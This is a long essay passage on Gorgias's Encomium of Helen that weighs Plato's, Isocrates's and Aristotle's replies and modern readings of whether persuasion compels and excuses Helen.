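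Socrates asks Phaedrus to imagine a man who claims to be a physician because he has drugs that warm people, cool them or make them vomit (268a-c). A real doctor would ask whether he knew which patients needed them, when, and how much. If the man said no, the doctor would think him mad. Socrates says that teachers of rhetoric are like this man, because they can produce pitiful or threatening speeches but don't know how to use them. This is also a fair criticism of the *Encomium*, because Gorgias lists the effects of speeches without saying who would benefit from which.

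A qualified speaker would need a good deal more knowledge. Plato sets out the requirements at 270b-272b:

1. He must know whether the soul is one simple thing or has several forms.
2. He must know how each form acts, and what acts on it.
3. He must match kinds of speech to kinds of soul, and be able to explain why a given speech persuades one soul and not another.
4. He must recognise these kinds in the people he meets, and know when to speak and when to keep quiet.

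Socrates adds that he must know the truth about his subject (277b).

This account concedes a lot to Gorgias. The skilled speaker will know why one kind of soul is "necessarily persuaded" by a kind of speech while another is not (271b). The Greek phrase uses *ananke*, the word for compulsion that is so important in section 12 of the *Encomium*. Plato therefore denies that any one speech works on everyone, but he allows that a speaker who understood Helen's soul might find a speech that was bound to persuade her. That would give Gorgias something he lacked, a reason to think that Paris's speech was irresistible to Helen. Even so, "necessarily" may mean only that the right cause always has its effect, which is equally true when a pupil follows a proof in geometry. The argument would also require Paris to have known how to classify souls, and no one suggests that he did.

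It is less clear what would keep such an expert honest. Socrates says that a sensible man would take all this trouble to please the gods, not his fellow slaves (273e-274a). But he also says that whoever knows the truth is best at finding things that resemble it (273d), so the qualified doctor of souls would also be the best liar. Plato can rule out the misuse of this skill only if people who know what is good always do it. Socrates argued this against Gorgias, but many readers have doubted it.

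The last part of the dialogue offers a better safeguard in teaching. Socrates prefers words that a teacher plants in a suitable soul like seeds, which he says can defend themselves and produce further words in other minds (276e-277a). He complains that readers who question a written speech only get the same words back (275d), and that reciters try to sway people without letting them ask questions (277e). In his story about the invention of writing, the inventor calls writing a *pharmakon* for memory, a word that Derrida later made the centre of his reading.

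Unlike a drugged patient, a learner of this kind can answer objections after the teacher has left and give reasons that the teacher never mentioned. This ability supplies what the division in the *Gorgias* lacked, and it doesn't require certainty. Someone who hears about a robbery can ask the witness how far away he was standing, and can later explain to a friend why she believed him, even though she never comes to know what happened. We could ask whether Helen could question Paris, and whether she could have defended her decision to someone who questioned it. If she could do neither, his speech was more like a drug. This test distinguishes kinds of persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether she was at fault for listening to a kind that allowed no questions.

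### Beliefs lost unwillingly

Plato comes closest to the question of blame in the *Republic* (413a-c), when Socrates is choosing rulers for an ideal city. They must hold on to the belief that they should always do what is best for it, so he asks how people lose their beliefs. People give up a false belief willingly when they learn better, he says, but they always lose a true one unwillingly. There are three ways to lose it:

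- *Theft*: an argument talks people out of the belief, or they forget it over time, without noticing the loss.
- *Force*: pain or grief makes them change their minds.
- *Bewitchment*: pleasure or fear changes their minds for them.

Gorgias had described speech as both compelling and bewitching. Plato separates these effects and classes persuasion by argument as theft rather than force. This weakens the excuse that Helen was compelled, but it supports the excuse that she was deceived. If Paris argued her out of a true belief that she ought to stay, she lost that belief unwillingly, and people don't usually blame the victim of a theft.

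Plato's account also distinguishes informing from misleading, but only by whether the resulting belief is true. Suppose a woman listens with equal care to two clever speeches and believes both, and the first corrects a false belief while the second removes a true one. On Plato's account, she changed her mind willingly the first time and unwillingly the second, although she did the same thing both times. He can reply that everyone wants the truth, so anyone who ends up with a falsehood has got something she did not want. That is a reasonable use of "unwilling", but it leaves open whether she could have resisted.

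Socrates next proposes testing the future rulers from childhood with tasks that might make them forget or be deceived, with hardships, and with frights and pleasures, and choosing those who keep their belief throughout. The tests would be pointless if every soul gave way. Plato therefore thinks that some people can withstand persuasion, but they are a small group whom the city has picked and trained. Their existence doesn't prove that Helen could have resisted.

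Socrates's views on wrongdoing excuse even more people. On Wilburn's reading of the *Gorgias*, Socrates distinguishes doing what seems best from doing what one wishes. Everyone wishes for what is good, so a tyrant who kills a man in the false belief that it will benefit him does not do what he wishes. Socrates later concludes that nobody does wrong because he wishes to, and that all wrongdoers act involuntarily (509e). This would clear Helen whether or not anyone persuaded her, and would also clear Paris.

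Yet Socrates says that a person who has become bad needs correction, and that just punishment either improves the offender or warns others (525b, 527b). Plato treats punishment as a sort of medicine, and a patient may need medicine whether or not the illness was his fault. So even if Helen left Sparta unwillingly, Plato would still ask what state her soul was in and what would improve it, whereas Gorgias in the *Encomium* treats the matter as settled once she is acquitted.

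### Socrates as a persuader

Plato's objections to rhetoric would be somewhat weaker if Socrates relied on it himself. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates insists on short questions and answers, and he lets the others take back anything they regret conceding (461d-462a). But he also puts pressure on them. He reminds Gorgias that possible pupils are listening (455c-d), which makes it embarrassing for a teacher to admit that he doesn't teach justice. Later he tests Callicles's praise of pleasure with examples so degrading that Callicles asks Socrates whether he isn't ashamed to mention them.

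Shame can make a man concede something false to save face, or make him see a real consequence of his view that he has avoided. The important difference from a drug is that Polus could see what had happened to Gorgias and complain about it, and Socrates then invited him to withdraw the concession.

Socrates's arguments don't always persuade. Callicles says that Socrates seems to be right but that he doesn't quite believe him (513c). Socrates blames Callicles's love of the people, and thinks he will be convinced if they examine the same questions often enough and better. So a person can resist even a good argument, but Callicles does so because of a desire, which is a bad reason and earns him no credit.

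Socrates then tells a myth in which living judges once tried living people, and fine bodies, noble families and friendly witnesses misled the judges. Zeus therefore ordered dead judges to try the dead, one naked soul looking directly at another (523a-524a). This court leaves no room for orators, yet Socrates uses the story rather as an orator would, warning Callicles that he will stand there gaping and dizzy and that someone may slap his face (527a). If this frightened Callicles out of a true belief, it would count as bewitchment in the *Republic*'s sense.

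Socrates can partly defend his use of the story, since he tells it after his arguments, not in place of them, and says Callicles could reasonably despise it if anyone had found something better and truer. But a listener who had not followed the arguments might accept his conclusion out of fear of the judges, and so have belief without knowledge. Socrates evidently thinks it is sometimes worth persuading people this way. His practice fits much better with the view that some persuasion is bad than with the view that all emotional persuasion is bad.

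### Rhetoric's nature and its effects

Later defenders of rhetoric borrowed the boxing argument and extended it. Isocrates and Aristotle argue that if we condemn rhetoric because some people misuse it, we must also condemn wealth and strength. The Roman teacher Quintilian added food, which can make people ill, and houses, which can collapse on them. They are attacking the principle that anything people can use to do harm is bad, which Barney calls the harm criterion. She agrees that this principle leads to absurd results, but denies that Plato's case against rhetoric depends on it. Plato claims that rhetoric is by nature an imposture, a skill at manipulation that passes for expertise in justice. Harm would then be the normal result of rhetoric, rather than the result of occasional misuse.

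Barney suspects that Isocrates and Aristotle misread Plato deliberately, though neither names him as the opponent. But she also notes that Plato seems to accept the harm criterion in two other dialogues, the *Meno* and the *Euthydemus*. Socrates argues there that health and wealth are not good in themselves, because a foolish person can use them badly, and that only wisdom is good in itself. A reader who knew those dialogues could honestly have supposed that Plato condemned rhetoric for the same reason.

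Barney seems right about what Plato meant in the *Gorgias*, but it is harder to say whether Plato proved it. A defender of rhetoric can ask how Plato knows its nature except by watching orators. If he is generalising from them, then Gorgias's success in persuading patients at the bedside counts against him, and if he is defining a word, actual orators may not practise what he has defined. Socrates himself says he isn't sure that Gorgias practises the rhetoric he is attacking (462e-463a), and he mentions a genuine art of rhetoric that Athenian statesmen have failed to use (517a). Barney leaves open how far this kind of critique can answer such a defender.

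Even if Plato proved that rhetoric is an imposture, he would only have shown something about speakers. Paris would be an impostor, and Plato and Gorgias could agree in blaming him. But people see through some impostors and not others, so the proof would not settle whether Helen could have seen through Paris.

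## Isocrates and Aristotle: why persuasion is not force

Isocrates, who ran a school of rhetoric in Athens in Plato's day, earned his living by teaching persuasion and had good reason to defend it. His own speech about Helen, which Larue Van Hook translated in 1945, opens with an attack on teachers who show off by arguing for absurd conclusions. One of them is Gorgias, who dared to say that nothing exists. Isocrates thinks such arguments are easy to make, and remarks that nobody who chose to praise bumble-bees or salt ever ran short of words. He wants teachers to prepare their pupils for public affairs, where a likely opinion about something useful is worth more than exact knowledge of something useless. Gorgias had treated people's reliance on opinion as the weakness that lets speech overpower them, but Isocrates thinks opinion is good enough for running a city.

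### A defence and not an encomium

Isocrates is kinder to an earlier author who chose Helen as his subject, but he points out a slip. The man says he has written an encomium but has actually written a defence. A defence is for people accused of a crime, while praise is for people who excel at something (14-15). Isocrates doesn't name the author. Van Hook takes him to mean Gorgias, but a note to J. A. Freese's translation leaves the question open.

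The complaint is fair, and it concerns more than the title. Gorgias clears Helen by attributing her departure to someone or something else, which leaves nothing in it to admire. Isocrates gives her a power of her own. He says that Zeus gave Heracles strength, which overpowers others by force, and gave Helen beauty, which brings even strength under its control (16). His first example is the Athenian hero Theseus, who thought life not worth living without her and carried her off when her guardians refused him. Gorgias's reasoning about what Helen saw would imply that the sight of her compelled Theseus and that he deserves no blame. Isocrates does not conclude this. He uses the language of conquest to compliment Helen's looks, and he describes Theseus as scorning the dangers, which is an act of Theseus's own.

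### Speech in place of violence

Isocrates gives his general account of speech in *Nicocles or the Cyprians* (George Norlin's translation, 1928), which he wrote as a Cypriot king's address to his subjects. He says that humans are slower and weaker than many animals, but that they stopped living like wild beasts, founded cities, made laws and invented arts because they could persuade each other and make clear what they wanted (5-6). He quoted the passage years later in the *Antidosis* (253-257), where he imagines himself on trial. Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Power of Speech* (2020) calls it a "hymn to logos". That label would also fit section 8 of the *Encomium*, although Gorgias calls speech a lord and Isocrates calls it our guide.

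Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, takes Isocrates to mean that people settle their conflicts by argument so that violence doesn't spread. As a reply to Gorgias, this shows that persuasion has better results than force, but not that the people persuaded were free to refuse. Speakers might have charmed the first citizens into living under laws, in which case Gorgias could count the founding of cities among the godlike works of speech.

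Isocrates has a better argument in section 8. He says that we use the same arguments to persuade others in public as we use when we deliberate alone. Gorgias had contrasted Helen's conduct with acting by "the plans of the mind". If planning is a kind of self-persuasion, then a woman who weighs what a suitor says is already using her mind. She can also argue the other side when nobody else is there to do it. A follower of Gorgias might reply that people who deliberate are overpowering themselves, but since nobody is stronger than himself, it is hard to see what "overpower" would then mean.

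The king is an awkward spokesman for persuasion. He offers to prove to the Cyprians that monarchy is the best government and he holds office justly, then asks who would not condemn himself to the severest punishment for disobeying (12-13). In *To Philip*, addressed to the king of Macedon, Isocrates says that only wealth and power can both persuade and compel. Isocrates therefore distinguishes persuasion from compulsion, but he knows that one man can use the same resources for both, as Themistocles tried to do at Andros.

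A remark in Isocrates's *Panegyricus*, a speech in praise of Athens, is more useful for judging Helen. He credits philosophy with distinguishing misfortunes caused by ignorance from those caused by necessity, and with teaching people to guard against ignorance and endure necessity. Gorgias had not separated deception from compulsion. If Isocrates is right, a deceived person may have to explain why she wasn't on her guard, which nobody asks of an abduction victim. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, worked out when each kind of misfortune excuses a person.

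### What counts as force

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (W. D. Ross's translation), starts from the fact that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon or pity involuntary ones. An act can be involuntary through compulsion or through ignorance. It is compelled only if its origin lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries him somewhere (III.1). A woman whose abductor carries her to his ship is compelled in this sense.

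Threats don't meet Aristotle's definition of force. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in fair weather, but he chooses to at that moment and moves his own arms. Aristotle calls such acts mixed and says they are more like voluntary ones. He allows pardon for someone who does wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature and which no one could withstand". But he finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, thinks anything could have forced him to kill his mother.

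If Paris persuaded Helen, she was further from compulsion than the captain, who wishes he could keep his cargo. She understood what Paris said, came to want what he offered and walked to the ship, so by Aristotle's definition he did not force her.

This would be a cheap victory if it rested on the definition alone, because Gorgias claims that speech can be as strong as force without touching the body. But Aristotle also considers the view, without naming anyone who held it, that pleasant and noble things compel us from outside. He gives three arguments against it:

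1. People do everything they do for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so every act would be forced.
2. People who act under compulsion find it painful, whereas people who pursue something pleasant or noble enjoy it.
3. It is absurd to blame the attraction and not ourselves for being easily caught, and to take credit for our noble acts while blaming pleasure for the shameful ones.

The first argument doesn't prove that attractions never compel, but it does show that the claim doesn't help Helen. If she would have been forced to leave and equally forced to stay, a judge learns nothing about her from the word "forced", and she is no more like an abducted woman than her neighbours who stayed at home. The argument from pleasure is weaker. The drug that Helen serves in the *Odyssey* leaves people cheerful, but nobody would say that a man who stopped mourning his son under its influence had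 chosen to stop. The charge of inconsistency applies to most of us, because we like to take credit for our good deeds, but not to a defendant who disclaims credit as well as blame, and on Gorgias's premises Helen can't claim any credit.

### A stone thrown upwards

Aristotle, in the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.8, H. Rackham's translation), says that people think persuasion is the opposite of force and necessity. Gorgias knew this common opinion and was attacking it, so the opinion alone doesn't answer him. But Aristotle then defines force in a way that explains the opinion. A stone moves upwards by force because its natural tendency is to fall. In general, a thing is forced when something outside it moves it against its internal impulse. Di Basilio (2020), in *Aristotle on the voluntariness of self-control and the lack of self-control*, argues that this definition is meant to cover everything in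 nature. Aristotle's human example is a man whose hand someone else seizes and uses to hit a third person, while the man's will and desire both resist.

Aristotle uses the definition in a dispute about self-control. Some people said that a man who drags himself away from a pleasure acts under force, because doing so hurts. Aristotle answers that the impulse is the man's own, and that he voluntarily follows where persuasion leads. But desire leads people without persuading them, because it involves no reasoning.

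Aristotle's disagreement with Gorgias is therefore partly about what "persuasion" means. Gorgias counts charm and the arousal of longing as persuasion, whereas Aristotle here uses the word only for what moves the reasoning part of a person. If Paris worked on Helen only by making her want him, Aristotle would say that she acted on a desire Paris had aroused, and would still call her departure voluntary.

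The rest of the disagreement is substantive. A stone thrown into the air still tends to fall, but after Paris's speech nothing in Helen resists leaving. For Aristotle, this lack of resistance makes her departure less like force, while for Gorgias it means that speech has overpowered her completely.

Di Basilio finds a further requirement in Aristotle's chapter, that the impulse behind a voluntary act must be natural to the person who has it. A new wish can meet this requirement even if it came from something the person just heard. A traveller who learns that a bridge is down wants to take another road, and that wish is his own because it follows from where he was already going. Helen's wish to leave, even one Paris gave her an hour ago, would also be her own if it grew out of things she already cared about. If it had no connection with them, Gorgias's comparison with drugs would be much more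 convincing.

### Arguments that are too strong

Later in the same chapter of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle acknowledges that many people count even love as involuntary, because its power goes beyond nature. He defines what is up to a person as what that person's nature can bear. He adds that inspired prophets think as they speak, yet we don't say that their words were up to them. Aristotle then quotes the Pythagorean philosopher Philolaus: "some arguments are too strong for us." The word for "arguments" is *logoi*, the plural of Gorgias's word for speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philolaus* (2003) dates him to about 470 to 385 BC, which makes him about fifteen years younger than Gorgias. Rackham's text has gaps in the sentence after the quotation, so it is hard to tell how far Aristotle would go, but he seems to accept that an argument could be strong enough to excuse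 someone.

Aristotle measures that strength differently in the two works. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he pardons people for giving way to pressure that no one could withstand, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he asks what the particular person's nature can bear. Helen's defenders should prefer the *Eudemian* measure, because if she was helpless against flattery, that would count in her favour. By the *Nicomachean* measure it would not, and Penelope, who resists many suitors in the *Odyssey*, would be evidence against her, although Penelope never had to resist Paris. But the *Eudemian* measure is very hard to apply. The only sign that Helen could not bear Paris's speech is that she gave way to it, and a woman who could have resisted but didn't try would also have given way.

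### What Helen did not know

That leaves ignorance. According to *Socratic Paradox in the Nicomachean Ethics* (McBrayer, 2009), Socrates declared that all wrongdoing results from ignorance and is therefore not culpable. Aristotle avoids this conclusion by asking what the wrongdoer was ignorant of. Someone may not know a particular fact about what he is doing, such as whom he is acting on, with what instrument or to what end. Merope, in a Greek legend, mistakes her son for an enemy, and a man may offer someone hemlock thinking it is a love-charm. This kind of ignorance deserves pity and pardon, but ignorance of what one ought to do deserves blame, because every wicked man suffers from it.

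Since Gorgias never reports what Paris said, we can only apply this division to things he might have said:

| What Paris made Helen believe | What she didn't know | Verdict by Aristotle's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Menelaus was dead | That she was deserting a living husband | Involuntary, if she was not careless and regrets it |
| The ship was going to a festival down the coast | That she was leaving for Troy | Involuntary, on the same conditions |
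| Troy was richer than it really was | How much she would gain | Voluntary, because she knew she was leaving her husband |
| A wife may leave her husband for a handsomer man | What she ought to do | Voluntary and blameworthy |

Aristotle requires regret because a man who isn't sorry when he learns the truth can hardly say that he acted against his will. In the *Iliad*, Helen wishes she had died before following Paris, which looks like regret, though she may only have been sorry about how things turned out. The condition about care comes from the practice of lawgivers. They doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober, and punished people for not knowing laws that were easy to learn. So Helen would have a poor excuse if she believed that Menelaus was dead without asking how Paris knew. Aristotle also distinguishes acting because of ignorance from acting in ignorance,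 as people do when they are drunk or in a rage. A juror enraged by an accuser may not know what he is doing, but his anger is the cause, and Aristotle doesn't excuse him.

This is a great improvement on the *Encomium*, because Aristotle can judge different lies differently. But a suitor rarely needs to lie about whether the husband is alive. He is more likely to tell a woman that life is short and that a great love matters more than a promise. If she believes him, he has changed what seems good to her, and she has no excuse under Aristotle's rule.

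### Argument, character and emotion

In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias agrees that rhetoric produces persuasion. Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, as Sarra quotes it, instead defines rhetoric as the power to observe what is persuasive in any particular matter, so a speaker can practise it well and still fail to persuade. Aristotle distinguishes three means of persuasion: the argument, the speaker's character and the hearer's emotional state. Gorgias combined all three in one power. Separating them lets us ask whether Helen went because Paris gave her good reasons, because a prince and a guest seemed trustworthy, or because he had stirred her feelings.

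A listener can check some of these means of persuasion more easily than others. Alexiou points out that Aristotle treats rhetoric as independent of the speaker's standing in society, whereas Isocrates does not. Helen would have been safer judging Paris by his reputation than by his manner, because a reputation is harder to fake in a short time. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the passions are no less human than reason, so feelings don't take a person over from outside, and what a man does from anger or appetite is his own act.

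According to Christof Rapp, whom Futter quotes, Aristotle's orator aims at a judgement, not at an action or a practical decision. Aristotle also separates opinion from choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.2-3), where he notes that some people have fairly good opinions and still choose badly. He defines a choice as a desire, reached by deliberating, for something in our power. Gorgias had left out this step when he moved from belief to action in a single phrase. If Helen went on impulse, without deliberating, Aristotle would say that she acted voluntarily but did not choose to go.

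Aristotle also thinks that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, and Barney reports his view that rhetoric tends overall to favour the true, the just and the better. Palamedes is an exception, and the tendency helps only when someone speaks for the truth. Gorgias mentions no one who argued against Paris, so Helen would have had to answer him in her own mind, as Isocrates says people do. Aristotle finds it absurd that being unable to defend oneself physically should be shameful when being unable to do so with speech is not, since speech is more proper to human beings. He is defending the study of rhetoric, but listeners also need to be able to defend themselves with speech.

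### How the good comes to look as it does

Aristotle doesn't excuse people who are wrong about what is good, but he considers the objection that everyone pursues what seems good to him and nobody controls how things seem (III.5). He replies that how things seem to us depends on our character, and that we are responsible for our character because we form it by what we do. People become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking, much as athletes train for a contest. They may later be unable to change, but they could have avoided becoming that way, just as a man can't call back a stone he has thrown but could have chosen not to throw it. On this account, Paris's speech persuaded Helen because of the character she had formed by her own actions.

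In the same chapter Aristotle remarks that there is no point in persuading people not to feel hot or hungry, because they will feel it anyway. Persuasion makes sense only for things in people's power, so Paris's use of it suggests that leaving was up to Helen. But this shows only that her leaving depended on her being persuaded, which Gorgias says too. It doesn't show that she could have avoided being persuaded.

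A defender of Gorgias can also ask who is responsible for Helen's character. *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics Book 10* says that people educate the young by steering them with pleasure and pain, and that learning to delight in the right things matters most for a good character. Parents, teachers and poets do most of this steering, much of it by talking. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle says that we don't speak of a child as acting, but only of someone old enough to act on rational calculation. So other people begin to form Helen's character before she does anything that would make her responsible for it. Suppose that the songs she heard as a girl taught her that a beautiful woman belongs to whoever is bold enough to take her. When Paris tells her the same thing, it seems right to her, because speech has also shaped the judgment she uses to evaluate his argument.

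Aristotle partly admits this, since he claims only that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our characters. He adds that if vice isn't voluntary, virtue isn't either. Neither this argument nor his complaint about people who take credit only for their noble acts will trouble anyone willing to give up praise along with blame.

But speech can also form a character that is hard to persuade. A girl whose teachers expected her to ask for reasons will probably ask Paris for some, and the questions are hers even though she didn't choose her teachers. The defence therefore works only in a more extreme case, that of a woman who grew up learning to believe whatever men like Paris told her and never had a chance to practise anything else. Aristotle would find it hard to blame her, because his reason for holding people responsible for their habits is that they could once have acted differently. Gorgias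 doesn't claim that Helen was such a woman, and by the time Paris arrived she was a wife and mother who had been making her own choices for years.

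## Modern readings: joke, advertisement or philosophy

Plato, Isocrates and Aristotle argued with Gorgias, or with views very like his. Most later readers of the *Encomium* admired its prose or found it tiresome, and ignored its argument. Volli (2012), in *Il logos è un potente signore*, thinks the speech probably survives because people kept it as a model of style. Other sophists' writings survived less well. Hermann Diels and Walther Kranz, in the standard collection of early Greek philosophy, accept only eleven short fragments of Protagoras, alongside twenty-nine ancient reports about him. For centuries, then, readers knew the sophists mainly through their critics, above all Plato.

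### The return of the sophists

G. W. F. Hegel, lecturing in Germany in the early nineteenth century, treated the sophists as a respectable part of the history of philosophy. He called them the teachers of Greece, who taught people to ask for reasons instead of taking custom and religion on trust. He admitted that a person practised in giving reasons can find one for anything, including a crime. But he thought that all education carried this risk and that Socrates and Plato built on what the sophists had begun.

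George Grote, an English banker and politician, bluntly defended the sophists in his *History of Greece* (1850). He argued that "sophist" was the name of a profession whose members shared no doctrine, so they could not have corrupted Athens with one. In his view, they prepared young men to think, speak and act in the city as it was, and shared their neighbours' morals. Grote saw Plato as the radical, who wanted to remake society and would have condemned any teacher who prepared pupils for the existing one. He added that Athenians had called Socrates a sophist too.

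Neither defence gave the *Encomium* much support. Hegel's lecture on Gorgias is about *On Not Being*, and proving that Gorgias was a decent professional doesn't make his defence of Helen good philosophy. Engler reports that in 1912 Heinrich Gomperz was still calling the *Encomium*'s reasoning a logical monstrosity. E. R. Dodds, in his 1959 edition of Plato's *Gorgias*, wrote of "dazzling insincerities". Spatharas (2001), in an article on Gorgias's patterns of argument, answers such judgements with Michael Gagarin's remark that for Plato "anything less than absolute truth was no truth at all". A reader with a less demanding standard of truth might find more to respect in the sophists.

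Scholars began to study the speech as a theory in the 1960s, after Segal's article on its psychology. In *Gorgias's Helen revisited* (1995), Edward Schiappa gave it a central place in the revival of interest in the sophists. A volume of essays edited by Ewegen and Zoller (2023) presents Gorgias as a subtle philosopher and Plato's Socrates as quite rhetorical. Scholars who take the *Encomium* seriously still disagree about why Gorgias wrote it.

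### The last word

The best evidence that Gorgias was joking is in section 21, where he says he wanted to write "an encomium for Helen and an amusement for me". The speech ends on the Greek word for amusement, *paignion*, which can also mean a toy, a game or a joke. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's 2017 account of her book *Helen of Troy* (2015), Ruby Blondell thinks Gorgias is disavowing every position he has taken. On this reading, his praise of Helen becomes praise of his own ingenuity, for an audience clever enough to recognize that he is playing.

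Volli goes further and calls the speech a fiction of a fiction, in which Gorgias only pretends to pretend to defend Helen. He cites the opening, where Gorgias says that truth suits a speech as beauty suits a body. Volli thinks that a man who had argued that nothing can be known or communicated could not have meant this, and that Gorgias makes no further use of the principles in the opening. But one of those principles is that it is wrong to blame people who don't deserve it, and Gorgias returns to it at the end, when he says that he has tried to undo an unjust blame. Volli's argument also requires Gorgias to have been serious in *On Not Being*, which is at least as likely to be a joke.

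The word *paignion* ("amusement") is little evidence by itself that Gorgias was joking, since a man can amuse himself with an argument he believes. Engler points out that Plato has Parmenides call his own exercise in dialectic a laborious game. Gorgias also calls the speech an encomium in the same sentence, which isn't accurate. Isocrates complained that the author of such a speech about Helen had written a defence and called it an encomium, so "amusement" may be just as loose.

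### Selling lessons

T. S. Duncan, writing in the 1930s, read the speech as an advertisement, and Segal thought it might have served as one. Gorgias gives the power of speech far more space than Helen's case requires. He also defends someone so notorious that a pupil might well think a man who could acquit her could acquit anyone. Aristotle reports in *Sophistical Refutations* that teachers like Gorgias gave their pupils speeches to learn by heart. He thought this method quick but unscientific, and compared it to promising to teach people how to prevent sore feet and then giving them shoes. The *Encomium* could have both advertised Gorgias's teaching and given his pupils a speech to memorize.

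John Poulakos proposed in 1983 that Helen stands for rhetoric itself, because both are attractive and unfaithful and have a bad reputation. Schiappa denies that the speech is a veiled defence of "the Art of Rhetoric". He calls his approach "predisciplinary", meaning he tries not to read later divisions between subjects into the text. He has argued elsewhere that Plato coined the Greek word for rhetoric. If so, there may have been no separate discipline of that name for Gorgias to defend when he wrote, and no rival called philosophy for him to attack. Luzzatto (2020), in *A Rereading of Plato's Gorgias*, replies that Gorgias himself made rhetoric a discipline and coined its name, and that Aristotle and the other ancient sources support this.

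It matters little to the *Encomium* who coined the word "rhetoric", because Gorgias could sell lessons in speaking without it. But Schiappa's warning counts against Poulakos's allegorical reading, which assumes that rhetoric was already recognised and had a reputation. It also counts against the view that Gorgias was siding with rhetoric against philosophy, since he writes about *logos* and lists philosophers' debates as another example of it.

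Section 12 is a bigger problem for the advertisement theory. There Gorgias says that the persuader does wrong because he uses compulsion. A teacher hoping to attract the sons of respectable families would not normally tell them that the skill he sells is a way of wronging people.

### An argument about responsibility

Rachel Barney's essay *Gorgias's Encomium of Helen* (2016), published in a collection on neglected classics of philosophy, takes the reasoning about blame seriously. In section 2 of the speech, Gorgias promises to add reasoning to the story, and much of what he says about opinion and sight concerns people in general. Barney distinguishes a broad conclusion he might intend, that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything, from a narrow one, that nobody is responsible for acts like Helen's, which are irrational, self-destructive or wrong.

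Whether or not Gorgias wanted it, his premises lead to the broad conclusion that people moved by speech deserve neither blame nor credit for what they do. Nothing in his account of speech limits it to bad results, so it also denies credit to a juror whom a true speech persuades. The narrow conclusion, that speech removes only blame, has some appeal because we explain a woman's keeping a promise by her reasons but ask what came over her when she ruins herself for no good reason. It would also let Gorgias go on praising people.

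Rickert (2023), in *Gorgias's Encomium to Helen as an Existential and Protreptic Logos*, thinks that Gorgias arranged the four causes in a cycle that allows degrees of responsibility. The list does begin with gods, who are outside Helen, and end with love, which is in her, so a reader might suppose that her part in the act grows as the speech goes on. If Gorgias thought so, his verdict doesn't reflect it, since he acquits her completely in every case.

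### Display, lesson or rebuke

In *Did the Sophists Aim to Persuade?* (2001), Gagarin argued that the sophists wrote works like the *Encomium* less to persuade than to explore arguments, show their ingenuity, and shock and please an audience. Section 5 supports him, since Gorgias declines to say who took Helen because telling people what they already know carries conviction but brings no delight. A speaker who mainly wanted to convince would have less reason to leave this out. However, Gorgias also says in section 9 that he must prove his point to his hearers, and in section 2 that he will end ignorance about Helen. Gagarin could reply that promising to prove something outrageous is part of the performance.

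Engler takes the promise to end ignorance literally and reads the speech as a lesson. Sophists trained pupils to argue both sides of a question and to make the less plausible side prevail. Engler thinks Gorgias puts his hearers through this exercise, leading them from the old opinion of Helen to a new one by steps they can accept. The speech would then replace one opinion with another, as section 13 describes. Jonathan Pratt also reads the speech as a lesson, but he imagines a reader training to be an orator, whereas Engler imagines a crowd. Gorgias says he wished to "write" the speech, which slightly favours Pratt, though Gorgias could have performed it afterwards.

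Engler's reading rests on a broad idea of education. He counts moving people from one opinion to another as teaching, and says his argument doesn't depend on whether they end up with knowledge or mere belief. By that standard, Paris educated Helen too. To count Gorgias as a teacher but not Paris, Engler would need to say what Gorgias's audience can do after the speech that Helen could not do after hearing Paris. One possible answer is that the audience can compare the old case against Helen with the new case for her, having heard both.

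An interpretation published in 2022 reads the defence as a covert rebuke. On this view, Gorgias believes that moral faults are intellectual errors, and that a few people have knowledge while most have only opinion. He can therefore excuse Helen's departure only by placing her among the ignorant, which is severe blame from a man who says in his first sentence that wisdom befits a soul. His last word calls the speech an amusement, and the interpretation takes this as a challenge to the audience to notice the trick and so prove wiser than Helen. This explains the last word well, but it conflicts with section 19, where Gorgias considers that Helen's love may have been an "ignorance of the soul", in André Laks and Glenn Most's translation, and says that people should regard it as a misfortune and not blame it. A rebuke for relying on opinion would also apply to nearly everyone.

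### What if the speech works?

Gorgias makes his claim about the power of speech in a speech, which causes a problem whether or not his audience believes him. If they do, then according to section 12 his words have compelled them, so their agreement is no sign that Helen is innocent. He has also treated them as Paris treated her. Engler raises this question and answers that all persuasion involves some violence, and that even Plato describes philosophers forcing people with their questions. This answer accepts the difficulty but doesn't remove it. If the audience doesn't believe him, the speech is evidence against his claim that speech overpowers the soul, because the most famous speaker in Greece has argued for it as well as he can and failed to persuade them.

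The failure is less damaging than it looks, because Gorgias can explain it the same way as Palamedes's failure, by saying that speech compels only the souls it persuades.

The speech's success is harder to deal with. A belief compelled by speech may still be true, as may one caused by a drug, but the hearer needs some way to find out. If she goes through the argument again and finds it sound, Gorgias's account implies that words have compelled her again. It also implies that the poets' words compelled his critics to think badly of Helen. Epicurus later argued that a man who says everything happens by necessity cannot complain about someone who denies it, because he must admit that the denial happens by necessity too. If all persuasion is compulsion, Gorgias likewise has no ground for telling people that they ought to think better of Helen.

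How badly this hurts depends on what the speech was for:

| Purpose of the speech | If it convinces us | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A plaything | We took a joke too seriously | No difficulty |
| An advertisement | Gorgias has shown that his product works, and has wronged his customers | We may still pay for lessons if he came close |
| A proof that all persuasion compels | Our agreement is no evidence for the proof | The claim survives, but without this example |
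| A display of ingenuity | An accident | No difficulty if we enjoyed it |
| A lesson | Gorgias has taught us by force | The lesson failed |
| A covert rebuke of Helen | We are as unwise as she was | We passed the test |

Blondell and Gagarin avoid the problem most easily, but if Gorgias wasn't trying to convince anyone, the *Encomium* is poor evidence that he believed speech to be irresistible, and much modern writing about his theory of persuasion loses its main source. Rickert says that Gorgias wants the audience to notice how their own participation gives speech its power. A listener who takes part is not much like a patient who has swallowed a drug. If Rickert is right, this point helps Gorgias with his own audience, but it makes Helen partly responsible for the effect of Paris's speech.

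If Gorgias is serious, he has to weaken his claim to avoid implying that his own speech overpowers its audience. He could say that only some speeches overpower people, and that his doesn't because he sets out his reasons in order and anyone can go back over them. He would still need to show that Paris didn't persuade Helen in the same way.

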